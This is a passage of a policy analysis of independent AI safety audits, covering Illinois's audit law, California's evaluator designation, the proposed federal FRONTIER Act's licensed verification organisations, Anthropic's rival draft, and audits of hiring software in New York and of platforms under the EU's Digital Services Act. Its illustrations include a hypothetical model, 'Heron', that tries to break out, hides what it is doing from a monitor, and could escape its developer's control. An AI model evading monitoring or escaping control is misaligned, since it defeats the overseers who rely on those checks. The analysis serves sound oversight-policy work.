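From 2028 each of these companies must hire an auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version from before final passage, requires the auditor to have demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts in frontier-model safety. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. No agency checks in advance whether an auditor meets these requirements,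 so the company decides.

The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law's safety rules. The main rule requires the company to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. As under the White House accord, the company sets its own thresholds for dangerous abilities and so can pass by meeting a lax standard, but Illinois makes the audit compulsory.

Under the engrossed bill, the auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, without redactions. The company may require the auditor to read it on the premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions protect secrets, but they could leave the auditor with few records that others could re-check.

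Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The company makes the redactions itself, but only for reasons such as trade secrets and security. It can also redact the version it provides to officials who ask for access to the report.

Officials could compare the audit with other information. The engrossed bill requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to send regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using models internally. If, a month after a clean audit, a company reported that a model had evaded its monitoring, officials would know which part of the audit to question.

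The bill also lets a developer comply by following an equivalent federal law that the state has recognised. A federal licence for evaluators, such as the one proposed in the FRONTIER AI Act, might then provide the approval that Illinois lacks.

| Question | California | Connecticut | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a company have an audit? | No | No | Yes, if it is a large frontier developer |
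| Who approves the evaluator? | The Government Operations Agency | The Department of Consumer Protection | Nobody in government |
| Who proposes the tests or standards? | Mainly the IVO, within the agency's criteria | The IVO, subject to the department's approval | The company, through its safety framework, within the law's requirements |
| What does the state receive? | A yearly report on the IVO's methods and funding | Data and a yearly report, in a form the commissioner sets | A redacted audit report |
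| How can the state act against a bad evaluator? | End its designation or remove it from the register | Revoke its approval | It has no approval to revoke |

### What designation is worth without reports or money

California's designation will be useful to companies that want an evaluator but cannot judge an evaluator's competence themselves. The state can turn away applicants that have no relevant experts or an obvious conflict of interest. But it judges an independent verification organization (IVO) mainly on its application, and an IVO that describes good methods there may still audit poorly.

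Suppose a designated IVO has an excellent method for testing safeguards but skips half the tests and gives Heron a favourable report. The agency later receives only a summary of the method. It had some say over who did the testing, but it has no way of knowing that the IVO did it badly.

Kalkar and colleagues recommend that the body that designates IVOs receive every full report, including the confidential parts. California would then need staff who could understand the reports and keep them secure, but SB 813 provides no money for this. AB 1405 lets the agency charge auditors for the cost of running the register, but it can spend the fees only with the Legislature's approval.

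The fees could also be high. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) records the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 20 auditors shared that cost, each would pay $250,000 to $500,000 a year, which might be too much for a small non-profit. That version provided for enrolment and complaints, so re-checks would cost extra.

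Supporters of a voluntary scheme reply that California needs auditors before it can require audits. Several earlier California bills lost their audit requirements before they passed. In a letter on AB 1405, business groups described AI auditing as "virtually non-existent" and short of standards and professional rules. The Assembly committee's staff concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who could do audits and how. Once California has a list of approved auditors, a later law could require companies to hire one, much as New York City requires audits of hiring software.

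Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she sees the California laws as a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. OpenAI called the laws a step in the right direction but would prefer a federal requirement.

The argument is reasonable, but an organisation that applies in California has to hire experts and prepare documents without knowing whether any company will pay for its work. Illinois's audit requirement will create some demand, but only from a few very large developers. It begins on 1 January 2028, the same day as California's deadline for publishing its criteria. The developers will therefore probably choose their first auditors before California has designated any, and California may then approve firms that already have those developers as clients.

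The need to build up a supply of auditors justifies approving them before making audits compulsory, but it is a weaker reason for not giving the state the audit results. California could have kept its scheme voluntary and still required IVOs to report their findings to the state, although some companies might then have chosen not to take part.

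## The FRONTIER Act: a proposal to license evaluators that companies hire

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require the largest AI companies to hire an evaluator with a federal licence. Each company would still choose its evaluator, but the evaluator would send its report to the government and the company at the same time. The bill would go further than California, which plans to approve evaluators but will not routinely see their findings, and Illinois, which requires audits but does not approve the auditors.

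### From the June draft to the July bill

The proposal to license evaluators first appeared in the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would have issued the licences. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office, the draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, nearly seven times its funding for 2026. CAISI could also have charged fees to evaluators and large developers, and paid technical experts above the civil-service scale.

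According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. The most disputed provision would have preempted, or overridden, state laws on the development of AI models for three years.

It also covered schools, jobs and cybersecurity, so as a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight committees. Its authors split it up, and eleven of the pieces passed the House science committee in July, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July.

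The $100 million was dropped in the split. The FRONTIER Act puts a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, in charge of licensing. It does not mention CAISI or authorise a budget, and the one fee it creates pays only for a register of large developers. H.R. 9363, the separate bill on CAISI, offers $20 million a year. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act alone, the new licensing office would have to wait for a later spending bill to fund it.

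### Which companies need an evaluator

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers. Developers in the higher tiers also have the duties of the lower tiers.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
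| Large frontier developer | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, and hire a compliance auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past three years | Hire a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) |

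A company needs an IVO only if it passes both financial thresholds. A start-up that had spent $15 billion on its models but earned only $3 billion would not need one, however dangerous the models were. The Under Secretary can raise the thresholds by regulation but cannot lower them, which could become a problem if better algorithms let smaller companies build dangerous models for less money.

The IVO looks only at catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

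- It gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that people could not get from public sources.
- It commits a cyberattack, or an act such as theft or assault that would be a crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

### The compliance audit and the IVO's assessment

The annual compliance audit closely resembles the one in Illinois, including its rules on auditors' experience, fees and financial interests. The auditor needs no licence and checks only whether the company has followed its own safety framework. The company then publishes a redacted copy of the report.

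The bill is unclear about how much of this report officials can see. One clause gives the Under Secretary and the attorney general a redacted version on request. Another requires companies to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions.

An IVO has a harder job because it assesses whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough. If the developer of the imaginary model Heron promises a monitor that catches half of the model's break-in attempts, the IVO has to decide whether half is enough. Neither the White House accord nor the Illinois law requires anyone to make that judgement.

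Under the bill, a company's safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose Heron will bring $2 billion in benefits over the next year, and a disaster would cost $50 billion. If the IVO puts the chance of a disaster at 1 per cent, the expected loss is $500 million and Heron passes, but at 5 per cent the expected loss rises to $2.5 billion and it fails.

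The bill does not prescribe this arithmetic, but any method of weighing benefits against risks has the same weakness, because nobody has seen enough AI disasters to tell a 1 per cent chance from a 5 per cent chance. Two competent IVOs could therefore disagree about Heron, and an official would struggle to prove either wrong. The test also allows a very useful model to be more dangerous than a less useful one. The Under Secretary must write minimum requirements for assessments, and could use them to specify how IVOs should estimate probabilities and whose benefits count.

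### Getting and losing a licence

The Under Secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to write the licensing rules. An applicant would submit a plan covering:

- the benchmarks and methods it will use
- how it will prescribe repairs and check that the company makes them
- how it will keep its methods up to date
- its subcontractors and the qualifications of everyone who will do the work

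To grant a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant has shown its independence from the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses meet the bill's standard. Panels of outside experts can advise on particular risks. California's agency has to consider similar matters when it approves an evaluator, but it doesn't have to make these findings.

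The independence finding could be hard to apply. Accenture, which sells services based on Anthropic's models, might fail it. But an IVO without donors would depend mostly on fees from a few very large AI companies, so a strict official could doubt almost any commercial applicant's independence. The bill leaves the details to regulations. It prohibits tying a compliance auditor's fee to its findings but has no such rule for IVOs, so the Under Secretary would have to add one.

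The Under Secretary must revoke a licence after finding any of the following:

1. The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
2. The IVO has departed from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
3. A change has compromised its independence from the AI industry.
4. Models it verified do not meet the bill's standard for managing catastrophic risk.
5. New technology has made its methods obsolete.
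6. It has broken its other duties under the bill.

An IVO can keep its licence after a model fails if it reported the problem, recommended an adequate repair, and can show that the model failed because the developer did not make the repair. This gives it a good reason to report problems, since staying silent to please a client would put its whole business at risk.

But somebody has to discover the failure. If Heron's weak monitor never causes an incident and nobody repeats the tests, a lenient IVO keeps its licence and its client. Revocation is also hard to use when there are few IVOs. If four of the five companies that need an IVO used the same one, revoking its licence would leave all four without an evaluator. The bill sets fines for companies but none for IVOs, so any milder penalty would have to come from the regulations.

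### One deficiency over 30 days

Suppose an IVO finds that Heron's monitor misses most of the model's attempts to hide what it is doing. The IVO finishes its report on 1 March.

1. **1 March:** The IVO sends the report, with a recommended repair, to the Under Secretary and the company together.
2. **15 March:** The company has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done or plans to do. It answers that it will rebuild the monitor after its next release.
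3. **22 March:** The IVO has 7 more days to give the company a signed opinion on this plan. It writes that waiting until after the release is not adequate.
4. **31 March:** By day 30 the company must send the Under Secretary a report that includes the IVO's main findings and its opinion. It must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original assessment.

The government learns of the weak monitor on the first day, whereas under the White House accord it might never find out. The government sees the company's answer and the IVO's opinion at the end of the month, or sooner if it asks for them.

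The company may still decide to put off the repairs an IVO recommends, because no clause plainly orders it to make them. It faces a penalty of up to $1 million a day only if it misses a deadline or misleads the Under Secretary. The Under Secretary's regulations must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", which could include cases where a company must make repairs. However, the phrase appears among the rules for licensing IVOs and may refer only to the IVOs' own mistakes.

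Fathom (2026), which supports the bill, asks Congress to give the government more ways to make companies close known gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

The bill does not require an IVO's approval before a company releases a model. An IVO must report at least every six months. If it learns that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must send a supplementary report within seven days. A new model released just after a routine report could be in use for months before the next report, unless the IVO or the Under Secretary decides that it needs attention sooner.

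### Emergency orders

An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary consults the Under Secretary but makes the decision alone.

The Secretary can first issue a provisional order that suspends or restricts the model's development, release or use inside the company. The order takes effect when the company receives it. The company normally gets a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent to wait.

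A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. If the company asks on the tenth day and the ruling comes on the fortieth, the Secretary has five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one expires. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after making a new finding.

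A company cannot go to court until there is a final order, except to bring constitutional claims. The federal district court in Washington can then overturn the order if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Violating an order can cost $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully risks up to ten years in prison.

This would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The administration could not use export controls for that purpose, as it may have done in June 2026 when it made Anthropic suspend two models for nearly three weeks. It could still use them for other reasons, so companies and officials would probably argue about the real reason for a restriction.

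### What the government can check

Officials would have good access to an IVO's paperwork. The Under Secretary and the attorney general could ask for the unredacted report and the material behind it, which the company and the IVO would have to keep for at least five years. The Under Secretary could also order a new assessment at any time, to reproduce earlier findings, check on repairs or respond to a change in risk. If an official read the transcripts from Heron's assessment and noticed that the IVO had tried only tricks that were two years old, the Under Secretary could order a new assessment to see whether the favourable result held up.

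But the bill gives the IVO, not the Under Secretary's staff, the right to examine the company's systems. To test the model, the staff would have to send a private evaluator or rely on CAISI's voluntary agreements with companies. The bill also does not settle who would choose the evaluator for a repeat assessment, or say who would pay for it. The Under Secretary may tell the company to obtain a new assessment, in which case the company could hire the same IVO again, or may require "a licensed IVO" to do one, which might allow the government to pick a different IVO.

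The bill's largest gap is that companies choose their own IVO. Suppose one licensed IVO spends three months attacking a model's safeguards and another spends three weeks. A company in a hurry would prefer the second. The Under Secretary can set minimum requirements, but an IVO could meet them and still do much less than its rival. The bill also does not stop a company from changing IVOs after a critical report.

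Fathom sees competition as a strength, because rival IVOs can improve their methods faster than Congress can rewrite a law. That seems right as long as IVOs compete on quality, which depends on the risk of losing a licence. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether the market was competitive and whether IVOs were independent of the industry, and it might find that competition makes it harder for IVOs to stay independent.

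### Immunity from lawsuits

People harmed by a catastrophe usually could not sue the IVO that had approved the model. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over losses resulting from a catastrophic risk of a model it assessed, except claims for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct.

The exception is narrow. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Under that definition, the IVO must have intended to achieve a wrongful purpose, known that it had no legal or factual justification, and disregarded a risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit. The victim must prove this with clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. An IVO that followed the bill and the Under Secretary's rules cannot have committed wilful misconduct,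 even if its purpose was wrongful.

Suppose a careless IVO runs only half of its planned tests, and Heron then shuts down a hospital chain's computers. Patients die and the chain loses $1 billion. The chain cannot sue the IVO, because the exception does not cover financial losses. The patients' families can sue but would probably lose, since carelessness is not wilful misconduct. The chain and the families could still sue Heron's developer, which gets no immunity under the bill.

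The argument for immunity is that few evaluators could survive such a case. METR's recent $71 million in funding commitments would cover about 7 per cent of a $1 billion loss. Insurers might refuse to cover risks that nobody can estimate, and then only very large firms, or organisations with nothing to lose, might be willing to apply for a licence.

This is a good reason to limit an IVO's liability, but a weaker reason to remove nearly all of it. Congress could cap damages at a multiple of the IVO's fees and still let victims sue over gross carelessness. As the bill stands, an IVO's main reason to be careful is the risk of losing its licence, which depends largely on whether the Under Secretary notices bad work.

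### The limits on giving power to private bodies

The US Constitution also limits how much power an IVO can have. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress cannot let private parties make legal decisions that bind other people without a public official in charge.

The doctrine's best-known case is Carter v. Carter Coal (1936), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers, together with miners' representatives, set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later, in Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins, the Court upheld a scheme in which private coal boards proposed minimum prices, because a public commission could approve, reject or change the proposals.

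The Court returned to the subject in FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires telecom companies to pay into a fund it runs to subsidise telephone and internet services. A private non-profit, the Universal Service Administrative Company, estimates how much the fund will need. The advocacy group Consumers' Research argued that this gave a private company the power to tax.

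The Court disagreed by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, treated the non-profit as an adviser and administrator working under the FCC. The FCC appoints the non-profit's board, approves its budget and can change its estimates before they affect what anyone pays. The Court relied on the FCC's authority to reject the estimates, though the challengers had complained that it almost always accepted them. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the result but doubted that the private nondelegation doctrine should exist as a separate rule.

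The FRONTIER Act would probably pass this test. An IVO can recommend a repair, give an opinion and refer a danger to the government, but it cannot fine a company or suspend a model. The Under Secretary approves the IVO's methods, and the Secretary must make a separate written finding before issuing a final order.

A bill that banned companies from releasing a model without an IVO's approval would be legally riskier, because it would give a private body a veto. Congress could reduce that risk by letting the company ask the Under Secretary to overrule the IVO. The Under Secretary would need to know enough to decide the appeal properly.

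The doctrine gives public control only limited protection. An agency can have final legal authority but approve everything it receives because it has too few experts to do anything else. The Under Secretary could do the same and still satisfy the Court's test.

### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026 Politico published a rival bill that Anthropic had been quietly showing to members of Congress. Like the FRONTIER Act, it requires independent evaluations and lets companies pay their evaluators as long as the fee does not depend on the result. The two bills differ mainly in who can be an evaluator and who can stop a model (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*; Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

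| Question | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be an evaluator? | An organisation with a licence | An organisation that registers and certifies itself |
| Can the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators? | Yes | No |
| When must an evaluator report imminent danger? | Within 72 hours of concluding that it exists | Within 72 hours of completing the assessment |
| Who can suspend a model? | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
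| What does the court do? | It reviews a final order after the Secretary has issued it | It decides every question itself before anything happens |

The FRONTIER Act could require evaluators to report serious dangers much sooner than Anthropic's draft would, although the deadlines look similar. If an evaluator discovers a serious danger in the second week of a ten-week assessment, the Act gives it three days to report the danger, whereas under Anthropic's draft it could wait until the assessment was over.

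Without licensing, the government could not turn away a poor evaluator or shut one down for careless work. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects evaluators under Anthropic's draft to compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. The FRONTIER Act has some of the same problem, but its IVOs can lose their licences.

The court procedure could make even a good evaluation less useful. The Commerce Department would have to build its own detailed case, and the judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. Hashim points out that the judge must consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

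If an evaluator reported that Heron could escape its developer's control, the Secretary could suspend Heron the same day under the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's draft would require government lawyers to first explain the finding to a judge who may never have seen an AI evaluation, while the developer's experts disputed it.

Anthropic has a reason to want a judge involved, because in 2026 the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon and later forced it to suspend its most advanced models. An official who can stop a model in an afternoon can also use that power to punish a company the president dislikes, and under the FRONTIER Act the company might wait weeks for a court to hear an ordinary challenge. To protect companies from abuse without delaying the response to a real emergency, Congress could let the Secretary act at once but require a judge to review the order within a few days.

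Critics also objected that the draft would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, and that it would never let the Commerce Department define what counts as a safe model. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) argued that a law that overrides state safety rules should at least create federal rules that can change over time. But Hashim considers the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and the automation of AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading AI companies had done, though weaker than the House bill.

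Anthropic said the draft reflected policies it had already published. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised changes after the criticism. Anthropic's head of federal affairs admitted that the wording on state laws was not precise enough.

### Support and opposition

Obernolte says the FRONTIER Act would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers clear rules. The act focuses on the largest companies, so smaller ones would face lighter duties or none, and all would have one national standard instead of many state ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). AVERI called the act the strongest federal proposal so far but asked for improvements, in a statement that Capitol Releases reproduced.

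The July bill would override state law on fewer subjects than the June draft, covering only disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of that risk, and incident reports. State laws on child safety, privacy and consumer protection would mostly survive. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says this change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group. But the bill also dropped the draft's three-year limit on overriding state law, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), another advocacy group, objects that the bill would restrict the states permanently.

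The timing adds to the problem, because the preemption clause would take effect as soon as the bill became law, while the federal audits would start much later. If the bill became law in July 2027, it would override Illinois's compulsory audits, due to begin in January 2028, but companies would have until July 2028 to hire their first compliance auditors. The deadline for hiring an IVO would be later still, a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one that can take on clients. If that license came in June 2028, companies could wait until June 2029.

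ARI also objects that companies would decide for themselves whether a dangerous model's benefits justify its release. An IVO can disagree, and the Secretary can step in if the danger is imminent, but the company makes the first decision and has a strong commercial reason to release. Requiring an IVO's opinion before release would partly address this objection, but it would slow companies down, and a shortage of IVOs could delay a safe model for months.

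### Where the bill stands

The FRONTIER Act has not had a vote. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and shows that the bill went to the energy and science committees the day it was introduced. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the pieces of the original package might reach the House floor together in December.

The November elections changed those plans by giving Democrats majorities in both chambers. Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, is in line to chair the energy committee from January, according to Keith's *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (2026). Trahan published a summary of a revised bill on 19 November. The bill would now leave in place state laws that protect people more than the federal law does, but its full text had not appeared by 29 November, according to Broadband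 Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The revision would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Without him, the bill could lose Republican support, which it may need because President Trump can veto it.

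In the Senate, Republican leader John Thune has drafted a competing bill on catastrophic AI risks with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

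## Audits already required by law: hiring software in New York and online platforms in Europe

The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, and Illinois will not require its first audits until 2028. But two older laws already make companies hire outside auditors to check their software, so there is some evidence of how such audits work in practice. New York City has required employers to audit automated hiring tools since July 2023. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes the largest online platforms pay for a yearly audit, and the first two rounds of reports came out in 2024 and 2025. In both places the company chooses its auditor. New York's regulator mostly waits for complaints, while the European Commission can open investigations on its own initiative.

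### The impact ratio

New York's Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or sorts people who apply for a job or a promotion. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), an employer may use such software only if the software has been audited for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

The main measure in the audit is the impact ratio. The auditor works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves to the next stage, and divides it by the highest rate of any group. For example, 300 men and 200 women might apply for a job:

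| Group | Applicants | Moved forward | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 300 | 120 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Women | 200 | 60 | 30% | 0.75 |

If the tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of race and sex. A tool could treat women and Black applicants fairly on average but still give Black women unfairly low scores, and only the combined figures would show it.

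US discrimination law has a rule of thumb, the "four-fifths rule", that a ratio below 0.8 may point to discrimination. The women's ratio of 0.75 is below that threshold, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the employer could publish the figure and keep using the tool.

The ratio also does not measure whether a tool picks good workers. A tool that chose people at random from a large pool would have ratios close to 1. The law does not require tests for bias by age or disability either. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, discuss further problems with the required tests, including which groups they cover and how reliable the data are. Their firm, Eticas.ai, has built software to help employers comply with the law.

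### Who counts as independent and who sees the audit

Wright and colleagues (2024) write in *Null Compliance* that an auditor counts as independent if it has no financial stake in the employer or in the outcome of the audit. The employer can therefore choose and pay the auditor.

The rules leave much of the method to the auditor, including how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers lease their tools from software companies, so neither the employer nor its auditor can usually examine the model or its training data.

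Employers post the audit results on their own websites. The city does not automatically receive a copy of the audit, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, keeps no central collection. An official who wants to check an audit has to find it or ask for it.

If an official finds no audit, the employer may still have done nothing wrong, because the law covers a tool only if the employer uses it in one of three ways:

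- The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

Two employers can therefore use the same software but have different duties. An employer that gives the tool's score half the weight in its decisions, and the interview and CV a quarter each, needs an audit, while one that gives the interview half the weight and the score a quarter does not. Each employer decides for itself whether its use of the tool requires an audit.

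### The search for published audits

In autumn 2023, a few months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues asked 155 students at Cornell University to look for audits as a job seeker might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. Of 391 employers, 18 had published an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Among the 267 employers with openings in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

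The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. The students could also have missed an audit that was hard to find on an employer's website. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one. They also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that answered said the law did not apply to them. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer saying that the law did not cover its tool.

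The sample consisted mainly of companies that hire Cornell graduates or offer many internships. It may not represent employers in, say, restaurants or warehouses.

The published results looked very good, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several also had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the audit. The published audits therefore probably make the tools on the market look better than they are.

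An employer with a bad audit result has a reason to hide it. The fine for breaking the law is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the people suing. One employer removed an audit with low ratios for two groups from its website before the study began. The employer did not reply when the researchers asked about the removal, but it may have taken the audit down because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

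Audits were still scarce a year later. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every one they could find by early November 2024. The 44 reports covered about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies.

### The state checks the city's work

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, examined how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called that enforcement "ineffective".

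The department relied on complaints, which often failed to reach it. State auditors posed as members of the public and called 311, the city's line for enquiries and complaints. The operators misdirected 75 per cent of the test calls, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law.

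The Comptroller's staff also re-checked the department's reviews of 32 companies with published audits. City reviewers had found one problem, but state reviewers found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results.

One company can have several violations, so the count does not mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The state reviewers also called the violations "potential" because nobody had fully investigated them. The gap is still large. According to DLA Piper, when the department decided whether companies had broken the law, it used neither its own workbook for such reviews nor the expertise available from the city's technology office.

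The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask some to demonstrate their tools.

The department refused to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also declined to investigate every potential violation the state had found, though it said it might look at some.

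The department's claim about widespread violations is weak because the department had reviewed only companies that published audits, and the employers most likely to be breaking the law published nothing.

Accounts differ on whether the department has to wait for complaints before it investigates. Wright and colleagues say the law gives it no power to start an investigation without one. According to Timko and Schmidt, who work for a consultancy that advises employers, the Comptroller found that the law allows such investigations but the department rarely carries them out. The city's reply fits the Comptroller's view better, because the department said it lacked resources, not legal power.

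The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

### Europe's audit rules

The DSA puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Among other things, they must assess the risks their services create, keep a public archive of advertisements and give researchers access to certain data. Under Article 37, they must also pay for a yearly audit of whether they have met these duties. The audit reports go to the European Commission, whose *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the details.

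The rules on independence are stricter than New York's:

- The auditing firm cannot have sold the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the 12 months before it starts, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards.
- It cannot have audited the same platform under the DSA for more than ten years in a row.
- Its fee cannot depend on the result.

The platform has to check that its auditor is capable and independent, according to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*. This makes the platform responsible for enforcing rules that are meant to protect the auditor from the platform.

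Auditors must reach "reasonable assurance", the higher of the two levels that accountants usually offer. This means they need enough evidence to state that the company complied, although they can still miss something. Under limited assurance, the lower level, auditors do fewer checks and report only that they noticed nothing wrong. Auditors grade the company's compliance with each duty as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and a single negative grade makes the overall opinion negative.

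The overall audit opinions are not very informative, because a platform that fails one duty gets the same grade as one that fails ten. According to Compact (2026), Wikipedia was the only one of 19 services to avoid a negative conclusion in the first round. In the second, 19 of the 21 services with published reports received a negative opinion. To compare platforms, a reader has to look at each duty separately.

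A platform must respond to its auditor's recommendations in an "implementation report", but it can refuse to follow them if it gives reasons.

The Commission does not have to rely on these audits, because it can demand documents and data, require a platform to explain its algorithms and inspect the company's premises. It can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. Each platform pays for this supervision through a yearly fee, capped at 0.05 per cent of its worldwide annual net income. The Commission has similar powers over AI models under the AI Act, but it buys much of the testing of those models from contractors.

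### Three verdicts on X

The Commission opened an investigation of X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023. In July 2024 it told X that it had provisionally found breaches of three sets of duties. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, finished its audit six weeks later and graded the same duties. BDO then replaced FTI and carried out the second audit. X's *Independent Audit* (2024) and BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) give the grades, and the European Commission's *Commission Decision* (2025) gives the final findings.

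| Duty | FTI, August 2024 | BDO, 2025 | Commission, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not deceiving users through the design of the site | Negative | No conclusion | Breach |
| Keeping a public archive of advertisements | Positive with comments on the search tool, positive on the contents | No conclusion | Breach |
| Giving researchers access to public data | Positive | No conclusion | Breach |

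FTI and the Commission seem to agree on the first duty, but for very different reasons. FTI failed X because X had no structured process for detecting "dark patterns", design tricks that push people into choices they would not otherwise make. FTI saw no obviously deceptive design, but it could not finish testing X's controls because the X employees it needed were unavailable.

The Commission objected to the design itself. Twitter's blue checkmark had meant that an account was authentic, but X began selling it, which the Commission found misled users about who was behind an account. If X had documented a good process for spotting dark patterns, FTI might have passed X even with the misleading checkmark still in place.

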